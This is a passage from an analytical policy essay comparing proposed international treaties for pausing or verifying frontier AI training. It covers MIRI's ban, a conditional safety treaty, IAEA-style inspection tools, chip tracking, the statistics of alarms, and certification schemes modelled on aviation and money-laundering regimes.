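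The drafters cite the bombing of Iranian nuclear plants in June 2025 as a precedent. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that moving chips to a few declared sites also makes those sites easier to strike. The November draft refers more mildly to assets that are easier to watch and disable. Iran's experience suggests a problem with the plan, because protective actions are supposed to end once inspectors verify that the threat is over, and Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites since the bombing.

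Staying out of the treaty would not protect X from any of this. Parties would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines to make them, and could take protective actions against it. If X joined and later wanted to leave, it would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its large clusters. This requirement is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT. But a government leaving to train a forbidden model would be unlikely to give up its chips first, and the company in X could complete three training runs in those 12 months.

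### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They reply that people could keep using existing models and that the authorities could exempt safe activities, including self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the training limit. This would preserve many of today's benefits, but not the discoveries that more capable general models might have made possible. If AI would have sped up medical progress, a long delay would also lead to deaths that could have been prevented. The treaty is worth these losses only if the danger is serious and the treaty reduces it.

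The delay could last for decades. The drafters would lift the restrictions only when, among other conditions, researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want governments to count on it being enough. Some AI companies hope to shorten the work by having AI systems do alignment research. The drafters answer that early systems may not be good enough at it and more capable ones may not be safe to rely on.

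The United States would also give up its technological lead. The drafters think that lead is worth little if the country that wins the race cannot control what it builds. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated will see this as a large concession to China in return for very little.

American sceptics can also point to Russia's breach of the INF Treaty and argue that China might cheat in the same way. An American company would find it hard to hide a forbidden run from its employees, journalists and courts, but China's government might find it easier. Stationing inspectors from both countries at every large declared site would reduce this imbalance. It would do less about a secret site, and the November draft lets China veto a challenge inspection there. Offering asylum to whistleblowers helps, but a Chinese engineer would still take a much greater risk by speaking out than an American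 one would.

Other critics could object that the treaty is too lenient because it leaves the chips in existence. A government that openly broke it could switch thousands of monitored chips from answering questions to training a new model almost at once. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a government that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters considered this but judged that monitoring would give enough warning without destroying so much useful equipment. That judgement depends on other governments acting within days, which no nuclear or chemical treaty has achieved.

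The treaty could also help governments control their own citizens. It would concentrate computing in a few supervised places and give officials reasons to question researchers and follow their careers. The website draft would also have officials monitor researchers' whereabouts, though the November draft drops this. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could give one to ten people unrivalled power. They propose to limit abuse through multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency.

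That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. It is less reassuring for a researcher in an authoritarian state whose government labels her work forbidden because it dislikes her politics. Governments that misuse Interpol's notices could now also accuse people of forbidden AI research. Under the November draft, a researcher's home state may supervise her interviews with foreign inspectors.

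The last objection is that governments do not want such a treaty, and the drafters agree. They wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop, but they expect this to change once leaders understand the danger. In autumn 2026, the leaders' appeal at the UN and the US-Chinese dialogue came slightly closer to the drafters' position, but neither included a plan to ban training runs.

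MIRI's If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies advises against beginning with smaller steps that let AI development continue, while MIRI's November draft includes a plan to build up to the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. A gradual start is more realistic, since most arms control has developed that way, but by the drafters' own reasoning it is also risky, because every year of delay spreads more chips around the world and makes models better at AI research. Once a model could do dangerous research, inspectors would have to monitor how people used it as well as what they trained, which is much harder. In August 2025, the drafters did not think existing models had clearly reached that point, but that assumption may have become outdated faster than any other in the treaty.

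### A treaty that pauses only dangerous models

A less drastic proposal would let companies train models of any size as long as they kept passing tests. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, call it a conditional AI safety treaty. Two of the three work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit.

The treaty would apply to civilian and military models above a computing threshold, but Scholefield and colleagues leave the figure open. They found that earlier proposals for international agreements set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The company in X would cross the lowest of these after about four minutes and the highest on the 29th day. A network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, which Kessler cited in the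 Fable 5 affair, is the network's American member.

Once a run was large enough, the company would face three kinds of checks:

- A safety institute or another public body would test the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings.
- Accredited private auditors could examine the company's security and its management of risk.
- The institutes could demand a safety case, in which the company presents evidence that the risk stays below a stated level. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of damage to a reactor's core.

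If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that its development paused. The company in X could complete its 100-day run if every test went well. This would preserve most of the benefits lost under MIRI's ban and might be easier for Washington and Beijing to accept. But the limit would depend on a judgement about a half-finished model rather than a number that inspectors can calculate.

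Nobody can yet make that judgement reliably. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer difficult biology questions is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, while one that can may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Tests can thus give some reassurance about weak models, but are much less informative about the strong ones that might need to be paused.

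How strict the conditional treaty would be depends largely on who has to prove what. The proposal requires the institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but it requires a pause only when they determine that the risk is unacceptable. Most likely, an institute will not be convinced either way. If training may continue in that case, the treaty will seldom stop anything. If training must pause, companies will have to prove the safety of systems that nobody fully understands, and the treaty could become nearly as strict as MIRI's. Scher and colleagues would choose a fixed limit because they doubt that regulators can tell in time when a model is about to become dangerous, and they want to stop well before that point.

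The conditional treaty would also rely heavily on the developer's own country. For security reasons, an institute may be able to examine the inner workings only of models from its own jurisdiction, and the other institutes would have to accept its results. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but they leave each state responsible for enforcing a pause. If X secretly supported the company, X's institute could pass the model at every stage. Y's institute might suspect false results, but without access to the weights it would have little evidence of its own.

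## Whether inspectors could find an unlicensed training run

Inspectors could probably find a training run as large as this one if X had declared the company's data centre and let them in. They would have much more trouble with an undeclared data centre. In either case, they would rely at first on old methods such as tip-offs, interviews and visits, because most devices that could show what a chip is calculating are still research projects.

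### Nuclear tools applied to computing

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) lists 24 tools the IAEA uses to judge a country's nuclear programme and looks for an AI equivalent of each. She asks which of these tools would be useful, but leaves open whether the world should have an "IAEA for AI".

The IAEA's system of voluntary declarations would be fairly easy to copy for AI. IAEA members can report more than their agreements require, such as exports of uranium ore concentrate, and can report monthly instead of yearly. Krawec suggests that AI companies could volunteer summaries of their computing use, incident reports and safety test results. She rates this as moderately feasible, since frontier developers already publish a document about the risks of each new model. But the company in X would be very unlikely to report that it was training without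 a licence.

The IAEA compares what states report with what its own inspectors find and what it learns elsewhere. Twice a day, one of its databases collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries. Krawec considers a public version for AI highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without any government's permission. It could include shipping records for computer hardware. Inspectors might use these to find a building, but could not learn from them what the chips inside were doing.

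For accounting, data centre operators would give a central authority a confidential list of their chips, memory, network equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates this as the least feasible of the three tools she examines in detail, because no such authority exists. Counting chips also reveals less than weighing uranium. A reactor changes the uranium it burns, but a chip looks the same after a forbidden run as it did before. Inspectors would have to account for the chips' time as well:

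Unaccounted-for chip-hours = chips × hours − idle time − time spent on work the inspectors have checked

Small errors matter more in a large data centre. Suppose inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the time of 100,000 chips, each as fast as those of the company in X. The missing 5 per cent equals the work of 5,000 chips, which could perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough for an entire unlicensed run. In the company's data centre, which has a tenth as many chips, the same percentage error would leave room for only 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the treaty's threshold.

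Seals and cameras would show whether anyone had moved or opened the machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting them in enclosures that show signs of tampering and having inspectors check a random sample. It also notes that data centres already have security cameras. However, engineers in a working data centre have to open servers to replace broken parts, while a container of plutonium can stay shut for years. Camera footage of a row of servers also wouldn't show whether they were training a model or forecasting the weather. Both tools would work much better after a stop order, when nobody has a reason to touch the chips. Inspectors could then seal the servers and watch the power meter, much as they monitored the closed buildings at Yongbyon.

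The environmental sampling used in nuclear inspections has no good equivalent for AI, because computing leaves behind nothing like uranium particles. Infrared satellite images may pick up a data centre's heat, but the heat disappears when the chips go idle. The most lasting trace of a training run is the model itself. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests testing models for unexplained improvements in ability. Such tests might expose a company that released its model, but inspectors cannot test a model they do not know exists.

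*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a counterpart to the IAEA's special inspections. Inspectors would look more closely at a developer after unusual computing activity, a credible outside report, a missing declaration or a run above the agreed threshold. The government could still refuse, as North Korea's did. Scher proposes search warrants from an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted in advance. X would then find it harder to dismiss a search as foreign interference, but someone in X would still have to let the inspectors in.

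### Checking what declared chips do

Baker and colleagues, whose RAND working paper has not gone through peer review, divide the inspectors' job into four questions:

1. Did the company really do the work it declared?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the declared chips do anything else?
4. Are there other chips that nobody declared?

Anyone trying to cheat will look for the question that inspectors are worst at answering, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest part. The paper therefore proposes six layers of verification. Each would eventually be able to answer all four questions by itself, so if one failed, the others could still answer them.

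| Layer | What inspectors would use | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Needs major research, and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Needs research and new equipment |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power use, plus repeats of declared work | Needs research and separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Usable now |
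| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Usable now, reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use, reliability unclear |

In the third layer, inspectors would check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The company would hand over two successive saved copies of the model, with the data and code it used between them. Inspectors would run that stretch again on their own chips to see whether the first copy turned into the second. If the company had faked 5 per cent of the stretches and inspectors repeated 50 at random, the chance of picking at least one fake would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent.

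Inspectors might still fail to recognise faked results, because researchers do not yet have complete tests for them. Genuine results may also differ slightly when a calculation is repeated, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Google DeepMind avoided this problem with its first Gemini models by using equipment that repeats calculations exactly.

Rerunning a company's declared work does not reveal other work on the same chips, so sensors would also measure the chips' power use. If the company was secretly using part of its capacity for other work, its declared jobs would seem to run too slowly or use too much electricity.

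No developer will want foreign inspectors to take away its weights. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small group of computers that the inspectors and the developer both guard. The inspectors would control the machines, and the developer would control what information leaves the room, ideally only a yes-or-no answer.

Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the clearest view of what the chips were running. Britain's AI Security Institute tried some of these features in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run safety tests on a model without exposing confidential information. But such features have a poor security record. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its and AMD's versions in 2024. If inspectors found a flaw that software could not fix, replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

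The layers that depend on people would be ready much sooner. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. Anyone on a team that large might disclose an unlicensed run. But a government could choose a small team, vet it carefully and watch it closely. As AI systems do more of the programming, the team could be smaller still, with fewer people who might object.

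Scher and Thiergart (2024) had reached similar conclusions the year before in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They found that inspectors could already visit data centres, count chips and install cameras, but most other methods needed years of development. They also argued that more access can often make up for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise rates inspections as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

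One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas is to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but give the group only a slow link to the outside. The link would be fast enough to send text to customers, but too slow for the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the data centre, but they wouldn't have to see the company's code.

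Another idea is to put a secure processor beside each chip to compare the chip's memory with the job its owner had declared. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. By late 2026, researchers were still working on much more basic problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster, as raw evidence of what the chips did. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) relies on measurements of the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 on a test bench, which do not show that the method would work in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

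Limited funding may be part of the reason. According to Baker and colleagues, grants for research on these secure processors came to $4.1 million in 2024, less than a tenth of what the invented run in X would cost. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) argues that research now could make later agreements easier by reducing their cost and governments' security worries.

### Looking for undeclared chips

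Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track chips rather than search for secret data centres. Several small data centres can increasingly work together on one training run, so an unlicensed run does not need a conspicuous building. Very few factories make the chips, and inspectors could record each chip there before anyone could hide it. Scher names TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung as the main makers of cutting-edge chips. Inspectors could then keep checking random samples of the recorded chips until the chips were destroyed, while exempting people who own only a few.

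A chip could also help prove where it is by replying to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply comes back within one millisecond, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres from the server. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another device could then answer in its place.

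Millions of chips left the factories before anyone kept such records. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that researchers can identify the companies that own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced. It estimates that they could do the same for all but about a million of the rest. Those million chips are unlikely to be all in one place, so this is only a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But the company in X needs only 10,000 chips, or 1 per cent of that million.

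Electricity use is another clue. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the company's data centre would draw 14 megawatts, about as much as a small town. An outsider might mistake it for a factory. A site ten times as large would be much harder to disguise, and *How to Catch a GPU* describes concealment at that size as difficult but does not rule it out. Some search methods need no permission from the country concerned, but others require access to its airspace or help from its power companies, which X would not offer if it supported the run.

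### Watching researchers

An agreement that restricted research as well as training would be even harder to check. Scher, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, lists 28 ways to check one but does not settle which research a treaty should ban.

Inspectors could look for secret projects using whistleblowers, intelligence services, interviews, search warrants and sting operations. At declared companies, auditors could work inside the organisation full-time, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could also read a company's code and report only suspected violations. Other methods would monitor what is running on chips, or keep capable models and research secrets from spreading.

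Three methods could start quickly: whistleblower programmes, interviews, and signed statements from several employees that their company is doing no forbidden research. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Most methods for checking how chips are used still need substantial research. AI code review is closer to being ready because programmers already use similar tools to find bugs, but inspectors would need to know that they had all the code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system.

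The main weakness of inspections is that they could miss small experiments. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents of computing power to develop. MIRI's treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so researchers could repeat much of this work without having to declare their hardware.

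A secret group would have more difficulty using what it discovered. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models, and testing them properly takes many more chips. If inspectors reviewed the code of every large declared run, they could look for unfamiliar methods and ask where they came from. The group would then also need a large secret data centre, and Scher considers such data centres the hardest problem for verification.

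Criminal penalties would discourage many people from trying. Scher guesses that banned research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. He also warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression. Some of the methods deserve particular suspicion. For example, scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening.

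### What earlier inspectors relied on

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compared 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. They distinguished inspectors whom one state sends to another from those who work for a new or existing international institution.

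Treaties between two countries used the countries' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate in two-country treaties. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, eight to nine times as much as rival states inspecting each other.

That ratio does not show that remote monitoring catches more cheats. The comparison omits the underlying rates, which could be 80 and 10 per cent, or 8 and 1 per cent. The difference may also come from what the inspectors had to watch. The IAEA monitors nuclear plants that operate all year, while American and Soviet inspectors often only had to count missiles at a base. A data centre is more like a nuclear plant in this respect, which is a better argument for continuous monitoring than the ratio.

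Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI inspectorate that would continuously monitor power-grid data, chip exports and cloud computing use, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. An unusual reading could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. They would also protect countries' own monitoring by satellite and other means. All ten treaty clauses in their data that forbid interference with such monitoring come from agreements between two countries.

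The agency would have trouble hiring staff who could understand what they were inspecting. It would need some of the same senior engineers that frontier AI companies employ, who may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The IAEA's tools are more useful than critics of an IAEA for AI suggest, but they would leave inspectors less certain about computing than about uranium. Krawec notes that critics have often dismissed the idea because the technology, the means of enforcement and the role of governments all differ. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls the agency a vital role model and credits it with uncovering Iran's hidden enrichment plants, although exiles had exposed them first.

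Chips have far more ordinary uses than enriched uranium, and the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A treaty based on FLOP avoids part of this problem, because inspectors need to establish only how much training took place, not what it was for. They would still have to distinguish training from other work, which is easier if customers' requests run on chips with slow outside connections.

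Inspectors who monitor chips could still miss a theft of the model weights, and Scher doubts that corporate security could protect the weights from a determined and well-funded state. But if inspectors control the large clusters, a thief can do less with an unfinished model, because completing it still takes thousands of chips.

Monthly checks like some of the IAEA's would be too slow to catch the run in X. But the company needs much longer than a month to obtain 10,000 chips and find the power for them, so inspectors who track deliveries could learn about the site well before the run. They would get no such warning if the company switched a lawful data centre from serving customers to training, and only continuous monitoring would be fast enough to catch that.

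Better algorithms would gradually weaken the system. After about 14 months of the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's drafters cite, a company could match the planned model in X without exceeding 10^25 FLOP. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to inspect more and smaller clusters. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot hold back a particular ability forever. They see its purpose as overseeing the newest models, so that governments understand them and can prepare defences before others catch up.

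### How sure inspectors should be before a stop

If cheating is rare, most alarms would probably be false, even with good instruments. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, one of which is cheating, with a test that detects 90 per cent of cheats but also raises an alarm at 2 per cent of lawful sites. The test would produce about 20 false alarms and at most one real one, so any particular alarm would have only about a 4 per cent chance of being real.

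A second alarm, from an equally accurate test, would raise the chance to 67 per cent, and a third to 99 per cent, provided the tests fail for unrelated reasons. A new cooling system might affect both the power readings and the infrared images, and then two alarms would be little better evidence than one. Inspectors who waited for all three alarms would miss 27 per cent of cheats.

How much certainty they need depends on what they order. If C is the cost of wrongly stopping a lawful run and H is the harm that a justified stop would prevent, the stop is worthwhile when the probability of a breach is greater than:

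C ÷ (C + H)

A ten-day pause would cost the company in X about €4.8 million in idle chips, at €2 per chip-hour. If a breach threatened €480 million of damage, a 1 per cent probability of a breach would justify the pause. Deleting the model would require a probability of 68 per cent, because €1 billion would be lost if the model turned out to be lawful. Two alarms would leave the probability just below that threshold, and three would be enough to reach it.

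By this rule, inspectors could order a pause after the first alarm. But pausing every data centre would cost the 20 lawful ones a total of €96 million, assuming each was as large as the company's. The 1 per cent also depends almost entirely on the guess about the damage. Someone who fears human extinction could justify a pause on a rumour, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated might never agree to a pause. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on the standard of proof before they knew whose data centre was suspected.

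Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors start with less intrusive steps. Inspectors would ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then use more intrusive tests. In an extreme case, they could demand that the company switch off some or all of its declared chips during the investigation. Nuclear inspections offer a modest precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the IAEA sometimes resolves a discrepancy by having a process line shut down for a recount.

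A brief pause after one alarm is therefore reasonable only if inspectors cannot get a second reading quickly. Deletion should require several independent kinds of evidence and a hearing, because a mistake would be permanent. The standard should be higher still for the attacks that MIRI's treaty would permit, because acting on a false alarm could kill people.

If X refuses the second check, the refusal should count against it. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and a treaty could make the refusal itself a breach. X might still have an innocent reason, such as protecting military secrets, so inspectors should first offer another way to answer their question. If X rejects that too, the inspectors would have good grounds to demand a pause while the chips were still running.

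## Certifying countries and shutting out the rest

An international body could also inspect governments instead of data centres. It would check whether each country licenses its AI developers and stops those that break the rules. Countries that passed would trade AI and chips with one another and refuse to trade them with the rest. Only the government of state X could shut down the company's training run, but it would have a commercial reason to do so.

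*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) works out this idea in detail. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify a country's whole system of regulation, not individual companies, and calls this method jurisdictional certification. Unlike the European Commission, the IAIO would not send requests to companies.

### From a licence to a trade ban

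The plan has four steps, each with its own incentive.

1. Standards. The IAIO and national regulators agree on minimum rules. Countries with strong AI industries have a reason to take part, because otherwise foreign competitors could gain an advantage by cutting corners.
2. National law. Each country requires licences for large models, for the companies that train them and for big data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest thresholds of 10^24 FLOP for a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre. A data centre may not rent chips to an unlicensed company, and it risks its own licence if it does.
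3. Audit. The IAIO checks that the law exists and that the country can enforce it. A country without enough specialists can ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, which would cost less than building an agency.
4. Trade. Certified countries ban imports of goods that involve AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell them chips.

Governments often fail to punish a treaty breach because each would rather let others give up the trade. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification. A country that kept selling chips to an uncertified country would then risk its own certificate. They concede that this could also backfire, since if one very large market left, others might follow one after another.

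The division of labour also protects companies' secrets. American officials would examine American developers, and the IAIO would examine the officials' work. However, the IAIO might not notice if X's regulator lied. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could keep a register of specialised chips, which it could compare with X's account.

The company in X would need all three licences, because both its planned run and its data centre are far above the thresholds. If X's government refused to stop an unlicensed run, the IAIO could only withdraw X's certificate.

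In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar bargain based only on chips. States without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. He also wants governments to halt large runs that break the rules, but the threshold he discusses is 10^26 FLOP, nearly three times the size of the whole run in X.

### What happens when a country fails an aviation audit

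The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, audits how governments supervise aviation, including how they license airlines and resolve safety problems. It publishes the results and can declare a "significant safety concern" if a government is not overseeing its airlines properly, but it cannot ground an aircraft.

National authorities impose the penalties for failing to meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses whether other countries' regulators meet those standards. If a country fails, the FAA can bar that country's airlines from the United States. It usually lets them continue their existing routes but not open new ones.

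Thailand went through both procedures. In January 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious faults in how Thai officials certified airlines, and by the end of March Japan and South Korea had blocked new flights by Thai carriers. ICAO published a red flag against Thailand in June. Thailand set up a new regulator that October, but the FAA downgraded the country in December. ICAO lifted its flag in October 2017, after Thailand had begun certifying its airlines again. The FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until April 2025.

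The American penalty can be limited. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines kept flying their existing routes to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, after Mexico had amended its aviation law. A similar rule for AI would let the run in X finish and might block the next one.

As evidence that the approach works, Trager and colleagues point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft, engines and navigation must explain much of this improvement. ICAO's mandatory safety audits began only in 1999, so they cannot explain earlier gains.

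### How the money-laundering lists work

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its assessors check whether a country has the necessary laws, and whether those laws achieve 11 results, such as convicting launderers. A country with poor results normally gets a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF can put it on the grey list and agree a plan with deadlines. The FATF puts the most serious cases on the black list and asks all countries to take extra precautions or apply stronger countermeasures against them.

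The FATF cannot fine anyone or close an account. Much of the harm to a listed country comes from foreign banks, which ask more questions about its payments and may drop customers there. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

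That is a very large effect, but hard to separate from the other troubles of countries on the list. In a 2009 study of earlier blacklists, Robert Kudrle found no consistent damage to tax havens.

The lists have led countries to change their laws. In June 2000 the FATF blacklisted the Philippines, which had no law against money laundering and very strict bank secrecy. A year later it threatened countermeasures from 30 September 2001. President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo signed a money-laundering law on 29 September. The FATF considered the law too weak, partly because banks had to report only transactions above 4 million pesos, and it set a new deadline of 15 March 2003. The Philippine Congress cut the threshold to 500,000 pesos, and Arroyo signed the change on 7 March. The country left the list in February 2005.

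Arroyo's signatures, one day and eight days before the deadlines, are good evidence that the threat worked. More generally, Trager and colleagues report that countries' compliance with the 40 recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. These figures mostly measure whether governments passed the recommended rules. Nobody knows how much compliance has reduced money laundering, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is hard to assess.

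The threat is weaker against a country that is already isolated or very powerful. North Korea has been on the black list for many years and has little foreign banking left to lose. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist Russia despite Ukraine's request.

### Would listing stop the run in X?

Listing X would take too long to interrupt a 100-day run. Even if the auditors arrived on the first day, at the speed of the Thai case the IAIO would publish its finding around day 150, seven weeks after the company had finished. X might also get a year to improve before being listed, as under the FATF's procedure. Even after a listing, the law may change slowly. The Philippines took 15 months to pass its first money-laundering law after the FATF listed it.

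An emergency procedure could be faster. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh within days after a Russian airliner crashed on its way from there. Certified countries could likewise close their markets to X as soon as they had good evidence of the run.

Even then, the company would keep its chips. If the trade bans began on day 20 and one chip in ten failed each year without replacement, the company would lose about 220 of its 10,000 chips by day 100 and finish roughly a day late. The chip ban would do more harm to its next model, which might need newer hardware.

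The bans would have to work through X's government. If X had a GDP of €500 billion and losing its certificate had the average effect that Kida and Paetzold found for grey-listing, X would receive €38 billion less foreign capital, almost 800 times the €48 million cost of the run. Most governments would close the data centre rather than accept such a loss, and many would never have let the run begin. Certification is therefore much better at deterring a government than at stopping a run that the government has already decided to support.

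That comparison may make the plan look easier to enforce than it is. Banks can easily identify a payment from a listed country, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer in X used the model to design a pump. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. They mention the audits that track certified timber from forest to shop, and say that some digital equivalents exist. A ban on selling chips to X, or on buying access to its models, would be easier to enforce than a ban on everything that X's AI helped to make, but it would put less pressure on X's government.

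The bans, like a refusal to renew chip licences, would hurt hospitals and others in X that had nothing to do with the run.

### Objections to the plan

Setting up such a system could take a long time. Trager and colleagues answer that governments could agree on its structure within six months of a summit, citing the convention that created ICAO, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month in 1944. But ICAO's mandatory safety audits, the part of its work that the IAIO would copy, began more than half a century after that convention. Belfield thinks building his institutions could take years or decades.

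The plan also relies heavily on chips. Belfield considers this an advantage, because many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods that governments control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. A few governments could therefore cut a country off from advanced chips almost completely. But any one of them could also ruin the scheme by refusing to take part, and a country that fears exclusion has a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. Belfield admits that his proposals would make much less sense if developers learned to train leading models with far less computing power or across scattered sites.

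A country that lost its certificate might complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Trager and colleagues argue that WTO rules allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, unless they are disguised protectionism. The IAIO's standards would help a government show that it had not invented a safety problem to favour its own companies. The restriction might also have to pass a necessity test, which depends on how important the aim is, how far the ban helps to achieve it, how much trade it blocks, and whether a milder measure would work.

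X could argue that other countries should take the milder measure of banning only the unlicensed model, not X's weather forecasts and car software as well. Those countries would reply that they aim to change X's regulation, which a ban on one model would not do. The outcome is hard to predict, but trade law would probably not delay the bans much. The WTO's appeal court has lacked enough judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can leave it unresolved by appealing.

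A larger gap is that the plan excludes AI systems that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues reply that companies do most of the advanced work. In 2022 the US government invested about $3 billion in AI, while American companies invested about $47 billion. They also hope that civilian rules will become a minimum standard for armies and that inspectors will learn methods that are later useful for military AI. They don't want to delay civilian regulation until governments agree on arms control. That is sensible as a first step, but X could use the military exemption, as it could under the EU's AI Act, and keep its certificate and its supply of foreign chips.

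### Rival groups around Washington and Beijing

Neither the United States nor the EU requires a licence to train a model, so neither would pass the audit that Trager and colleagues sketch. If the IAIO refused to certify the United States, other countries would have to stop buying the leading American models and refuse to sell the United States chips made in Taiwan, which they seem very unlikely to do. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also give them a say in whether they passed the audit.

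*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, proposes starting with a few major players and letting their trade policies attract the rest. By autumn 2026 two groups of countries had formed, though neither certifies anyone. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

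The ten signatories did not include Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, or the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only supplier of the machines needed to make the most advanced ones. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

China has its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the treaty to create it in July (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). By November it had 38 founding members, and that month China became the first of them to approve the treaty (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). China says the organisation will concentrate on practical partnerships and on helping poorer countries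 build their abilities.

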